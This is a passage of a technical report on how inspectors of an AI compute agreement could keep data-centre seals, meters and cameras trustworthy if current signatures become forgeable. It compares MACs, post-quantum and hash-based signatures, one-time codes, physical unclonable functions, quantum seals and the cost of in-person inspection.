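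Simmons's chaining could also work with MACs, which would be clumsy but would need no public keys. The host's module and the inspectorate's module would each add a code made with a different secret key, and neither side could produce the other's code. In a dispute, both would hand their keys to an arbiter. Each side would deposit a hash of its key in advance, so that it couldn't hand over a false one. A side could still publish its key and claim that the other had used it to forge the record, so each day the parties would also have to give the arbiter a hash of that day's messages.

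A plain MAC is enough when the inspectorate is the only party that relies on the reading. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin compare MACs with ECDSA for test-ban inspections. They recommend MACs for large volumes of routine data, because they are faster, and signatures for critical evidence, because the signer can't later deny sending it. If ECDSA can be forged, this division gives the most important evidence the weakest protection, and that evidence would need a post-quantum signature.

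### The Red Box

The Red Box, an arms control device from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses both kinds of key. It collects data from a group of sensors, verifies that the data came from authentic equipment, and signs it (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014, *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*). The host then reviews the data, removes anything too sensitive to release, and forwards the rest to the inspectorate. Presumably the sensors share secret keys with the box, and the box makes the public-key signature.

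This would suit a data centre in which many small sensors can't make a post-quantum signature. The inspectorate could replace only the Red Box's signature and leave the sensors alone. Unlike an ordinary gateway, the Red Box would also detect if the host altered readings on their way from the sensors. But until the inspectorate replaced the signature, the Red Box would be easy to attack, because the host holds all the data before headquarters sees any of it.

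Removing part of a signed record would normally invalidate the signature. *Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods* (Hughes, 2021) describes a way around this, using a photograph from a mock inspection as an example. The software cuts the photograph into eight pieces, hashes each one and combines the hashes into a single Merkle value. If one piece shows a confidential document, the host withholds it and supplies only its hash. The inspector hashes the other seven pieces, adds the missing hash and checks that the final value matches the original. If a box signed this final value, the host could black out a piece and the signature would still be valid.

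### How much do post-quantum signatures cost a battery?

Post-quantum signatures keep the advantages of joint use, but they are much larger than ECDSA signatures. The table gives rough estimates for a seal that sends six messages a day, with a 48-megahertz processor that draws 15 milliwatts and a radio that sends 100 kilobits a second and draws 100 milliwatts. LMS is a hash-based scheme that is stateful, meaning the device has to keep track of which keys it has already used.

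| Method | Bytes added to each message | Joules a year to compute | Joules a year to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 32 | Under 0.1 | 0.6 |
| ECDSA on P-256 | 64 | About 2 | 1 |
| LMS, with 32,768 one-time keys | 1,612 | About 10 | 28 |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 | About 3 | 42 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 | About 5,000 | 140 |

The idle electronics of a Sandia-style signature chip use about 190 joules a year, and a large lithium cell holds roughly 200,000, so ML-DSA or LMS would barely shorten the seal's life. The cell could power even SLH-DSA at six messages a day, but each signature takes about two million hashes, which would keep this processor busy for two and a half minutes and delay an alarm by that long.

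A processor with a built-in hashing circuit could cut the delay to seconds, and such processors are cheap. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a device for arms inspections that uses one and costs about $100 to make.

The panel that reviewed the lattice papers recommends the highest security level, which requires larger signatures. At that level, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, and the most compact SLH-DSA signature takes 29,792.

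For a power meter, the number of signatures matters more than the size of each one. A meter that signed a two-byte reading every second with the smallest version of ML-DSA would send 209 megabytes of signatures a day to protect 173 kilobytes of readings. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) explains that instruments usually collect readings into blocks and sign each block. With one block every 15 minutes, the signatures would total about 230 kilobytes a day. The meter should still send an alarm immediately, without waiting for the block to end.

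### Signatures made from hashes

Hash-based signatures would remain secure in case C, when lattice signatures fail. A toy version can sign one digit from 0 to 9. The seal generates two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, hashes each nine times and publishes the two results. To sign a 4, it reveals *x* hashed four times and *y* hashed five times. The checker hashes the first value five more times and the second four more times, then checks that both results match the published ones.

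A forger could hash the first value once more to turn the 4 into a 5. But the signature for a 5 also needs *y* hashed only four times, and nobody can run the hash backwards to get it.

Using the same pair of secrets twice lets the host forge signatures. If the seal also signs a 7 with them, it reveals *x* hashed seven times and *y* hashed twice. The host can then take *x* hashed four times and *y* hashed twice, and keep hashing them to produce a valid signature for a 5 or a 6.

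LMS signs the hash of a message in much the same way, and uses a Merkle tree to tie thousands of one-time keys to one public key. A seal sending six messages a day could run for 15 years with 32,768 keys, but would run out of keys in under six months if it had only 1,024. The seal already numbers its messages, so it can use the number to choose the key. It has to save each new number before signing, or a host that cut the power at the right moment might make it use a key twice.

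A device using SLH-DSA doesn't need to count the keys it has used, because there are so many that it can pick one at random with almost no risk of a harmful repeat. This is why SLH-DSA signatures are so large. A seal could sign every message with ML-DSA and, once a day, use SLH-DSA to sign a hash of all the day's messages. The daily signatures would take about 800 joules a year to compute. If the lattice cryptography behind ML-DSA were broken, the inspectorate would still have trustworthy reports, up to a day late.

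NIST's search for more schemes may produce smaller signatures. *Quantum-resistant authentication* (González-Tablas and González Vasco, 2025) describes candidates based on systems of quadratic equations or on maps between elliptic curves. It also reports that many promising schemes of the first kind turned out to be insecure, and that an attack broke SIKE, a well-known key-exchange scheme of the second kind. An inspectorate that can't easily replace its seals therefore has good reason to prefer hash-based signatures.

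### Can a sealed device be updated safely?

Some equipment may support a new algorithm without a new circuit board. According to Brotz, Sandia built its fast ECDSA processor on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can reprogram. The chip would still need enough capacity for the new algorithm's larger calculation.

Getting the update to the device safely is harder. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a trial of equipment for a test-ban monitoring station. On command, the station's authentication system changed its key pair, and the operators then retrieved the new public key. As with Britain's smart meters, a host that could forge the old signatures could send that command itself. It could also replace the new public key on its way to headquarters. Switching to ML-DSA wouldn't prevent this, because headquarters would have only the old, forgeable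 signature as evidence that the new key was genuine.

An inspectorate can prepare for this when it installs a device:

- **A reserve key.** The inspectorate makes a post-quantum key pair and stores the hash of the public key in the device. If the old scheme fails, headquarters sends the public key, and the device checks it against the hash before accepting any update signed with it. The host can't find a different key with the same hash.
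- **Hash-based signatures on updates.** The device only has to check these, which takes a few thousand hashes for LMS. Headquarters keeps track of the one-time keys. The NSA already recommends LMS and a similar scheme, XMSS, for signing software.
- **A shared secret.** The inspectorate loads a secret key by hand and authenticates every update with a MAC.

Each method protects the software sent to the device, but the new public key that the device sends back also needs protection. The updated device could authenticate that key with a MAC, or an inspector could collect it in person.

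Generation 2 and 3 seals already hold a secret encryption key. The inspectorate might be able to use it to authenticate an update if the seal's existing software allows this and nobody has given the key to the host. Devices without any of these protections need a visit.

### One visit for several years of readings

The simplest repair for a device in the field is to load a MAC key by hand. Using the key adds almost nothing to the device's energy use, and the key works beyond the next battery change as long as it stays secret. For a Sealing Array seal, one visit could restore remote reporting for four or five years.

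Coram and colleagues worry about the number of keys and the copies of them kept outside the seals. An inspectorate could reduce both problems without public keys. Headquarters could store one master secret and calculate each seal's key by hashing the secret together with the seal's serial number. It would have one secret to guard instead of 300, although a thief who got it could impersonate every seal. Two inspectors could each carry half of the data needed to make a key, so that bribing one wouldn't be enough to get the key.

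The seal and headquarters could also each replace their shared key with a hash of that key after every message. A host that stole the current key couldn't work out earlier keys from it, so it couldn't rewrite earlier messages in the seal's memory, but it could still forge later ones.

Johnston and colleagues object to using MACs for treaty monitoring. They point out that a MAC's security rests on a belief about how much computation an attacker needs, and that some older codes failed unexpectedly. That is true, but there is no sign that current MACs are failing. They also argue that a device can't erase a long key quickly enough when somebody breaks in. But they assume that a MAC key needs at least 128 bytes, and a modern one needs only 32, which would take about 32 millionths of a second to erase at the speed they give for two bytes.

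Their worry about undetected break-ins is more serious, and it limits how long the inspectorate should wait between visits. According to Baldwin's 2016 report, if an inspection finds signs that any instrument's tamper-indicating enclosure was breached, the inspectorate can't trust any data released since the last good inspection, even if the data passes its cryptographic checks. A seal that goes four years between inspections therefore puts up to four years of reports at risk.

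### Codes that no amount of computing can break

The digit-substitution pad designed by Johnston and colleagues encodes each digit with a fresh random table and doesn't rely on a hard calculation. It is a variation on the one-time pad, a cipher from about 1917 that adds a random digit, used only once, to each digit of a message. The ordinary one-time pad keeps a message secret but doesn't stop a host from changing it.

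Suppose the meter on the hidden run reads 1210 kilowatts and the random digits are 3907. Adding them digit by digit, dropping any tens, gives 4117. The host knows how much power its chips are drawing, so it subtracts 1210 from 4117 in the same way and recovers the random digits. It can then add them to 0300, the reading for idle chips, and send 3207 instead of 4117.

With the random tables, the host would have a one in nine chance of guessing the code for a first digit of 0. In this case, any wrong guess would produce a reading of at least 2000 kilowatts, which is more than the servers can draw. If the meter sends a reading every 15 minutes, the host's chance of guessing correctly for all 28 readings in seven hours is about 1 in 5 × 10^26.

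The pad is much weaker for a single event. If a door sensor sends one digit, 1 for open and 0 for closed, the host has a one in nine chance of hiding an opening. The sensor would have to send a longer code for each event.

The protection for later readings is also limited. Even if the recorder erases its two-byte secret in time, a host that has copied the remaining tables has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the order in which the recorder would have used them. A longer secret would easily fix this.

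According to Johnston and colleagues, a four-gigabyte memory stick holds enough tables for two-byte readings taken once a second for almost three years. The host may suspect that the stick also contains spying software, so the inspectors can bring several and let the host choose one to install and keep another to take apart. The designers acknowledge that nobody can use these tables to prove anything to a third party.

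### Wegman–Carter codes

Mark Wegman and Larry Carter, then at IBM, described a better way of using one-time secrets in 1981. The device and headquarters share two secret numbers, *a* and *b*. In a toy version, all the arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by 101, and the code for a message *m* is:

code = *a* × *m* + *b*

If *a* is 37, *b* is 58 and the message is 12, the sum is 502 and the code is 98. To change the message to 13, the host would have to add *a* to the code. It can't work out *a* from what it has seen, because for every possible value of *a* there is exactly one value of *b* that gives 98. Its chance of guessing the right code is 1 in 101, however powerful its computers are.

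A real system divides by a prime number *p* of about 2^127. It splits a long message into *L* pieces, multiplies the first by *a*, the second by *a*², and so on, and adds *b* to the total. The host's chance of forging a message is then at most:

*L* / *p*

For a 1,000-byte message in 67 pieces, the host's chance of success is less than 1 in 10^36 per attempt. This bound holds because the host can replace one message with another only if *a* solves an equation that has at most *L* solutions.

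The device has to use a fresh *b* for each message. If it used the same *a* and *b* for the messages 12 and 20, the host could subtract one code from the other and solve for *a*. Using a fresh *a* as well protects old records from a later break-in, because the device will already have erased both numbers. With 32 bytes of secrets per message, a seal would need about 350 kilobytes for five years, which fits on a very small memory chip.

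The Wegman–Carter code seems better than the digit pad for nearly every purpose. Both use up about 32 bytes of secrets for a two-byte reading, but a forger is far less likely to succeed against the Wegman–Carter code. The digit pad's main advantage is simplicity, since it needs only a table and a few hundred machine instructions, which a suspicious host can examine.

AES-GCM, which protects suite 0 smart meters, uses the same idea but generates the one-time numbers from a short AES key. This saves memory, but the authentication code's security then depends on AES again. AES remains secure in all three cases, so few inspectorates would need the pads' stronger guarantee enough to justify carrying them.

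### Remote versions of the anti-evidence seal

Johnston and colleagues have also applied the idea of the anti-evidence seal, which erases a stored secret when somebody opens it, to live monitoring. They call this "Town Crier". In a simple version, the seal would hold a secret list of random numbers and send the next one every four hours. Opening the seal would erase the rest of the list.

If both sides want to check the numbers, the seal can use a hash chain like Galileo's. For five years of service, it would pick a random starting number, hash it 10,950 times and give the final result to the host and the inspectorate. Every four hours, it would release the previous value in the chain, which either side could check as a Galileo receiver does.

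If somebody opened rack 12 at 02:14, the seal would erase the starting number, and the host would have no valid value to send at 04:00. Headquarters would know something was wrong but couldn't tell an opening from a fault. Each report adds only 32 bytes and uses no public-key mathematics, and the method works in all three cases. It also meets most of Simmons's requirements, because the inspectorate can't invent a "closed" report either.

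But the seal can signal only one thing, so an inspector has to visit and start a new chain after an authorised repair or a false alarm. These seals would suit chips in storage much better than racks that technicians open every week.

### Are old signed records still worth anything?

Suppose the inspectorate received a signed message in 2025 reporting that rack 12 had been opened, and everyone learns in 2027 that the signature can be forged. The inspectorate knows it has had the message since 2025, but the host can claim that the inspectorate forged it in 2027, and a third party can't tell from the signature who is right. The inspectorate also can't be sure of the messages from 2025 that reported no problems, since the host may already have been able to forge them.

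A hash log solves the first of these problems. At the end of each day, headquarters combines the hashes of all the day's messages into one 32-byte value and gives copies to the host and some other states. If someone later disputes a message, anyone can recompute the value and confirm that the message existed by that date. The log can't show that the message was genuine when it arrived.

An inspectorate with years of signed records should therefore hash the whole archive as soon as it can, because waiting extends the period in which somebody could plausibly have added a forgery. Hashing needs no new equipment on site, and the resulting hash is short enough to print in a newspaper.

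The same method can protect data that inspectors collect by hand. Baldwin insists on signing even this data, because otherwise nobody could validate it after the inspector took it away. The Hash Box offers another way to validate it. An inspector inserts a memory card, and the box hashes every file, sorts the hashes numerically, hashes the sorted list and displays the result, which both sides write down. The host can then take the card away to look for trade secrets, and supply only the hashes of any files it withholds. The final value changed when Hughes and colleagues drew a red circle on a jacket in one photograph.

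Arms inspectors had a simpler solution under two Cold War treaties. Hughes recalls that they used instant cameras that produced two prints, one for each side. A hash gives both sides a similar record of a digital picture without revealing the picture to either.

The box can store the hashes of only a few hundred files, so a camera that takes a picture every minute would fill it within a day unless the files were combined. A rigged box could also display a false value, so Hughes and colleagues propose giving the box to the other side for examination after each use, which is practical because the box is cheap.

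A hash also doesn't show that the original picture was genuine. A host might load prepared pictures into the camera before the inspection. Hughes suggests that inspectors include an object in the picture that the host couldn't have predicted, or choose the exact second to take each picture.

### Which replacement suits which case?

The table assumes sound housings and secrets that the host hasn't stolen.

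| Replacement | Case A | Case B | Case C | Can the host check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA signatures | Holds | Forgeable | Forgeable | Yes |
| ML-DSA signatures | Holds | Holds | Forgeable | Yes |
| SLH-DSA or LMS signatures | Holds | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| MAC with a key loaded by hand | Holds | Holds | Holds | Only after the inspectorate releases the key |
| Digit pad or Wegman–Carter code | Holds | Holds | Holds | Only after the inspectorate releases the secrets |
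| Hash-chain seal | Holds | Holds | Holds | Yes |

In case A, moving to P-384 or RSA may be the quickest repair for devices that already support them. But it would be a poor use of an inspector's visit, because a broader advance or a quantum computer would break those signatures too, and the inspectorate would have to repeat the work. Loading a MAC key by hand during the visit takes no more effort and stays secure in all three cases.

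Case B calls for post-quantum signatures wherever the host or a third party needs to check the data, and MACs elsewhere. ML-DSA is the practical choice for cameras and meters that send a lot of data. For case C, the inspectorate would need hash-based signatures, at least on software updates and on a daily summary of each device's messages.

Most of these replacements need at least one visit to the device, because either a secret has to reach it or a new public key has to leave it, and the host controls the network in between. No visit is needed if the device already holds a suitable secret or a reserve key, or if the inspectorate updates it before the host can forge the old signatures. It may already be too late to make that update for devices that use 256-bit elliptic curves.

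## Can a physical object answer a remote challenge without a secret key?

Almost every replacement for a forgeable signature leaves a secret in a device on the host's premises and depends on the device's housing to protect it. Some researchers have looked for objects that need no secret. The inspectorate would send such an object an unpredictable stimulus, called a challenge, and only the real object in its original state would produce the correct response in time.

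The usual starting point is a physical unclonable function (PUF), an object whose behaviour depends on random details of its manufacture that nobody can reproduce. One kind is a clear block full of tiny particles that scatter light. A laser shone through the block makes a speckled pattern that changes with the angle of the beam. Before giving the block to the host, the inspectorate records the patterns for a few thousand random angles. Later it sends the host one of those angles, compares the host's answer with the recorded pattern and crosses the entry off.

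A Cobra seal's light pattern is hard to copy, but each seal has only one, so a host asked for it remotely could send the same photograph every time. A PUF with many challenges avoids this because the verifier can send a new challenge each time. Being able to forge signatures wouldn't help the host answer these challenges. González-Tablas and González Vasco treat PUFs as one of three main families of quantum-resistant authentication, alongside secret-key methods and post-quantum signatures.

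### Virtual proofs of reality

*Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014) proposed using such objects to prove physical facts at a distance. The inspectorate prepares the objects, and the host may open and study them as much as it likes.

To let the host prove a temperature, the inspectorate leaves it a circuit containing a ring of logic gates that settles into one of two states. The challenge selects which gates take part, and tiny differences between those gates determine the state. For about 6% to 10% of challenges, the outcome changes with temperature but is fairly steady at any one temperature. Engineers normally discard these challenges, but Rührmair would use only them. The host states the temperature, and the inspectorate sends challenges that it tried at that temperature before handing over the circuit.

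The inspectorate has to record answers for every temperature that might come up, so the list grows quickly. Suppose it wants to check one circuit every four hours for five years, with 60 possible temperatures. Each answer is a single bit, which the host could guess half the time, so each check needs about 20 challenges to reduce the chance of guessing them all to one in a million. The list would need 10,950 checks × 20 challenges × 60 temperatures, or about 13 million entries.

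To prove a distance, the host shines a laser through one scattering block and then another, producing a pattern that depends on the gap between them. The method can detect changes in the gap about as small as the wavelength of the light, but it doesn't work for gaps of a metre or more, so it can't show which city a chip is in. To let the host prove that it has destroyed a block, the inspectorate first encloses a second block inside it. The host answers challenges for the pair, dissolves the outer block, and then answers challenges for the inner one, which it couldn't have measured while the outer block was intact.

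*Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reported proof-of-concept experiments confirming that the optical and circuit-based versions work. It also described a way to prove destruction with quantum systems, which the experiments didn't cover.

All these proofs concern the object the inspectorate left behind, but the inspectorate may want to know about something else. A host running 1,000 chips that it has declared idle could detach the temperature circuit from the server and keep it somewhere cool, where it would correctly show a low temperature. The inspectorate would therefore still need a seal, or something like one, to hold the circuit in place.

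### Learning to imitate the circuit

In *Security Evaluation and Enhancement of Bistable Ring PUFs*, Xu, Rührmair and colleagues (2015) trained machine-learning models that could predict the ring circuit's responses. Combining the outputs of more than four rings defeated the methods they tried, but other designs have also proved predictable, and Rezaei (2024) still describes PUFs that accept many challenges as vulnerable to this kind of attack.

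In *Trustworthy Proofs for Sensor Data using FPGA based Physically Unclonable Functions*, Chatterjee, Sahoo and colleagues (2018) pointed out another weakness, that the circuit might behave the same way at two different temperatures. Their design adds the thermometer's reading to the challenge, so each temperature range gets its own answers. They tested it from −20°C to 80°C. Their own attack on the design, after training on 200,000 challenges and answers, predicted a whole four-bit answer about 39% of the time.

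However, they assumed an outside attacker who doesn't have the circuit. The host does have it, and could add a false temperature to the challenge. The circuit's reliability across the whole temperature range was 79% to 88%, so the real temperature changes only a minority of the answers. The host would therefore often get the answer the inspectorate expects. This design seems better suited to authenticating a thermometer to its owner than to checking whether its owner is lying.

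### A room full of mirrors

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) turned a whole room into a physical unclonable function (PUF). They were mainly interested in stored nuclear warheads, but also suggested using the method in data centres.

Their room was a steel container six metres long, holding empty steel drums. Inside stood a frame with two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on a motor that could turn it to any of 200 positions. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off the mirrors, drums and walls before they reach the other. A challenge is a set of 20 mirror positions, and the answer is the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies. An inspection would work like this:

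1. Inspectors install the equipment, seal the room and measure the answers to a random list of challenges. They keep the list secret from the host.
2. From headquarters, the inspectorate sends a challenge perhaps once a minute.
3. The host turns the mirrors to the positions in the challenge and returns the measurement within a short time limit.
4. The inspectorate compares the answer with its list and deletes the entry.

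Each measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so inspectors would need roughly 58 hours to record enough answers to send one challenge a minute for a year. They can save time by mixing in decoys, which are random challenges whose answers they never measured and which the host can't tell from real ones. If nine in ten challenges are decoys, six hours of measuring would be enough, and a host that had altered the room would have about a 0.2% chance of getting through an hour without facing a real challenge.

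Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the answers clearly more than they ordinarily varied over four weeks. Moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

The host could forge the report about the seal on rack 12 without tampering with the measurement, but to forge the room's response, it would have to work out what response the undisturbed room would have produced.

### How long before the host can predict the answers?

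The host can't record every answer in advance. Each mirror has about eight meaningfully different positions, so there are about 10^18 combinations, and measuring them all would take about 15 billion years. A full simulation of the radio waves would be about a thousand times larger than the largest that supercomputers have run, and the host would have only a few seconds to run it.

Machine learning is the more serious threat. Tobisch and colleagues collected more than five million challenges and answers and trained several kinds of model on them. They counted the system as broken once a model's average error fell within the normal range of measurement noise, a standard that favours the attacker. The best model, a neural network with eight hidden layers, broke the versions with few mirrors, but a million examples weren't enough for it to break those with 16 to 20.

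The error fell steadily as the training data grew. Extending that trend suggests that an attacker would need about 3 million examples to break 16 mirrors and 11 million to break 20. Collecting them would take roughly two weeks of continuous measurement for 16 mirrors and eight weeks for 20. The host could then empty the room and use the trained network to answer challenges.

More mirrors would help, because the two estimates imply that the data needed grows with about the sixth power of the number of mirrors. At that rate 40 mirrors might last around eight years, but this goes far beyond anything the team measured. The team also assumes that better networks would improve the attack only by a constant factor. An inspectorate should be wary of relying on that assumption when the host is one of the world's leading AI developers.

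### Quantum optical seals

A host with fast enough equipment might cut an ordinary seal's fibre, read the coded light and feed a copy into the other end. Quantum seals are designed to prevent this by using light that nobody can copy exactly.

*A tamper-indicating quantum seal* (Williams, Britt and Humble, 2015) describes a seal built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that uses pairs of entangled photons. Measurements of these pairs are correlated in a way that independent photons can't reproduce. If the host measures a photon and sends a replacement, the entanglement disappears. The seal should detect such an attack within ten seconds with a probability above 99.99%. The chance of a false alarm is one in a billion per ten-second interval, which works out to about one false alarm every 300 years. The seal would also detect a change of less than a millimetre in the length of the loop.

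*Fiber-Optic Quantum Seal* (Urayama, Brif and colleagues, 2021) describes Sandia's version, which sends randomly encoded pulses of light around the loop and compares the returning pulses with the ones it sent. Measuring the pulses disturbs them, so a drop in the match raises an alarm.

According to *Quantum Security for the Physical Layer* (2014), a quantum seal stores no secret information such as a key. That is true of the fibre loop, but the seal still has to send its result to headquarters as ordinary data over the host's network. If the seal signs this report with ECDSA, a host that can forge ECDSA signatures can fake a report that the seal is closed, just as it could for any other electronic seal. Urayama and colleagues say their pulses also authenticate data, but this would protect the report only if the special fibre ran all the way to headquarters.

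The IAEA knows of no way to bypass the loop of its current electronic seal, so quantum seals strengthen a part that is already fairly strong.

### Do these methods need no cryptography?

Tobisch and colleagues say that their system needs neither secure communication channels nor tamper-resistant sensors at the site. This is mostly right once the set-up is complete, because a host that alters an answer fails the check and an eavesdropper gains nothing from used entries. However, an outsider could still make an honest host look guilty by corrupting the messages. Rührmair's proposal assumes that this does not happen.

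The inspectors must, however, keep the list of challenges secret during set-up. If a hidden camera shows the host the mirror positions that the inspectors try, the host can repeat them while the room is still intact and record the answers itself. It could do the same if the inspectors sent the list home over the host's network, encrypted with a key that the two ends had agreed on using elliptic curves, so the inspectors should carry the list home themselves.

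| Method | Measured beforehand | What must stay secret | What still needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering block or circuit | Answers to random challenges, at each temperature or distance | The list, and any details that would let the host imitate the object | The list on its way to headquarters, and the object's attachment |
| Room with mirrors | Answers to random mirror positions | The list | The list on its way to headquarters |
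| Quantum seal | The normal match between light sent and received | In Sandia's version, the random values of the pulses until they return | Every report to headquarters |

The list also runs out, like a one-time pad. The inspectorate can't refill it remotely, because the host would see the new challenges and answers too. A MAC key is far easier to install and lasts for years. But the list exists only at headquarters, so the host gains nothing by opening the equipment. An inspectorate that distrusts its tamper-responding enclosures might decide that this protection justifies the extra work.

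Even an object without a stored key can contain secrets. Most physical unclonable functions (PUFs) have hidden physical details, such as manufacturing variations, and an attacker who learned them could break the PUF's security (Rührmair, *Towards Secret-Free Security*, 2019).

Rührmair's 2014 paper sketches a "public" proof that would avoid both problems. Anyone could simulate the object's answers, but the real object would always respond faster than any simulation. The inspectorate would need no secret list and could check the answers later, more slowly, on its own computers. But nobody had built a suitable temperature sensor when he wrote the paper, and network delays would have to be small compared with the object's speed advantage. A host with 100,000 AI chips could also reduce that advantage by running unusually fast simulations.

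### Is a data centre stable enough?

The drums in the container stood still, but the contents of a working data hall move. Fans, vibration and heat affect radio waves, though moving air itself hardly does. Two experiments inside computer cases give some idea of the size of these effects.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tests a system with two antennas inside a server. A monitor compares the radio signal between them with a reference and erases the server's secrets if the signal changes too much. Plugging in the server shifted the signal because the power supply's fans started, and booting it shifted the signal again. For ten days, the team switched the processors between idle and full load while a robot pushed a one-millimetre needle into the case. After the team discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most, the system could usually tell the needle from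 normal operation. However, about 30% of the places the needle could reach were in a region that the signal barely covered.

The second experiment used a narrower range of frequencies in a desktop computer that also held a panel of 64 adjustable reflectors. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) set the alarm threshold with one fan switched off. With the reflectors at random settings, turning the fan on made an average of 83% of undisturbed measurements look like tampering. A higher threshold stopped the false alarms but missed 77% of needle insertions. They then searched for a reflector setting that reduced the fan's effect. With that setting and the original method of choosing the threshold, false alarms fell to 2.4% and missed needles to 20%.

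At one check a minute, a 2.4% false alarm rate would still mean about 35 false alarms a day, although the inspectorate could wait for several failures in a row before responding. A data hall has thousands of fans, and a technician walking down the aisle disturbs the signal much more than a drum moving by a millimetre. Replacing a server is worse, because it permanently changes the room and makes every remaining answer on the list wrong. If technicians replaced hardware every week, inspectors would have to visit every week to measure a new list.

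The room method also can't detect changes inside closed metal cases. The host could take the chips out of a server, close the case and put it back within a millimetre of where it was, so each case would need its own seal or antennas.

The method therefore suits a locked store of spare chips much better than a working hall, as long as inspectors seal the boxes too. It might also suit machines that the parties have agreed to switch off, since starting their fans would probably change the answers. An undisturbed store should give the right answers again after a power cut, so the inspectorate wouldn't have to send anyone.

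In working racks, anti-tamper radio may be more useful for detecting when a case is opened than for answering remote challenges. It can be fitted to existing servers, and the team got satisfactory results with radio chips costing less than $5 each. A server or sealed recorder protected this way could keep a MAC key and erase it when somebody opened the case. This would again depend on a stored secret, and the device would have to treat any loss of power as possible tampering. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues found that an attacker who knows how an intrusion changes the signal can transmit another signal to cancel the change. Their defence is to vary the reflectors' settings, which works only while the attacker doesn't know them.

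## What would more in-person inspection cost?

An inspectorate that can no longer trust signed readings must either refit its devices or send people to read them. Nuclear inspection is the best guide to what sending people would cost, because the IAEA publishes figures on its inspectors' work.

### How much inspection does the IAEA do?

The newest figures are in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's annual report has the latest count of days in the field, from 2024. The 2018 column uses figures published by the American Nuclear Society.

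| | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 3,136 | 3,155 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | 14,777 | – |
| Seals verified (installed, in 2018) | 24,800 | 26,000 | 25,800 | Over 24,000 |
| Cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 | 1,359 | Nearly 1,400 |
| Facilities read remotely | 137 | 165 | 167 | – |

Between 2018 and 2024, the IAEA connected 30 more facilities to remote monitoring, yet its inspectors spent more days in the field. The number of days might have risen more without remote monitoring, because the agency also had more nuclear material and more facilities to check.

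The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved its inspectors about 277 person-days in 2010, roughly 2% of a typical year's field effort. According to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), remote transmission relieves inspectors of collecting data at the site. They still have to travel there to measure the uranium and plutonium. Remote readings could save an AI inspectorate much more, because a burst of computing can be over in hours.

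The IAEA is also relying more on electronic reports. It has begun to replace the EOSS, the electronic seal that uses a shared secret key, with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. The word "asymmetric" suggests that the new seal uses public-key cryptography.

According to the IAEA, about 275 of the roughly 870 people in its safeguards department regularly went on inspections in 2022. The headline of a more recent heise online article, *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, gives a higher number. Divided among 275 inspectors, the days spent in the field in 2024 come to about 54 each. Inspectors spend much of the rest of the year preparing visits, reviewing data and writing reports, so an inspectorate has to hire far more people than it has in the field on any one day.

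The IAEA's safeguards budget in 2018 was about €138.6 million, or roughly €10,000 for each day inspectors spent in the field. That average includes laboratories, analysts and satellite images, so an extra day of inspection should cost less. The average leaves out some equipment that member states donate. The agency's whole regular budget was about €432 million in 2024, but much of that goes to other work, such as nuclear safety and medicine.

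### How many inspectors would 100 data centres need?

The number of person-days on site in a year is:

sites × visits per year × team size × days per visit

Sending a team of four to each of 100 data centres for three days every month would take 100 × 12 × 4 × 3 = 14,400 person-days a year. The IAEA's worldwide total of 14,777 days is in a different unit, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

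The IAEA reports its field work in calendar days, which include travel and rest. NEI Magazine quotes the head of safeguards using the same unit for 2023. The agency also uses the person-day of inspection, which counts only days when an inspector has access to a facility, for up to eight hours per inspector. The 14,400 figure is closer to a count of person-days. If each trip also takes two days of travel, the total rises to 24,000 calendar days, about 1.6 times the IAEA's field effort.

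A team that visited four neighbouring sites in one trip would travel for two days instead of eight, which would cut the total to 16,800.

If each inspector spends 54 days in the field, 24,000 calendar days of inspection would take about 450 inspectors. If the IAEA has as many as 350 inspectors, each one averages fewer days in the field, and the same work would take nearly 570. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course, and the last two courses had 11 participants each. At that size and two courses a year, training 450 inspectors would take about 20 years. A new inspectorate could run much larger classes, but it could not do so in the weeks after somebody breaks a signature scheme.

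Even this effort leaves little time at each site. Suppose the four inspectors work in pairs and the site has 300 seals. Over three eight-hour days, a pair can spend just under ten minutes on each seal, with no time left to count chips or read instruments.

### Would a random visit catch a hidden run?

Regular visits won't catch a short run, because the host can wait until the inspectors leave. Suppose instead that visits come at completely random times, with an average gap *T* between them, and that the host starts a run of length *L* when no inspector is present.

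Divide the run into *n* short moments. The chance of a visit beginning in any one of them is *L* / (*nT*), so the chance of no visit at all is (1 − *L* / (*nT*))^*n*. As the moments get shorter, this approaches e^(−*L*/*T*), where e is about 2.718. The chance that inspectors arrive during the run is therefore:

P = 1 − e^(−*L*/*T*)

| Length of run | Quarterly visits on average | Monthly | Weekly |
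|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| 1 day | 1% | 3% | 13% |
| 7 days | 7% | 21% | 63% |
| 29 days | 27% | 61% | 98% |

The 29-day run in the earlier example used 1,000 H100 chips to reach 10^24 operations, the limit above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training. A data centre with 100,000 chips could do the same computing in seven hours. Inspectors who visited monthly would have a 1% chance of being there during the run. To have a 50% chance, they would have to visit about every ten hours.

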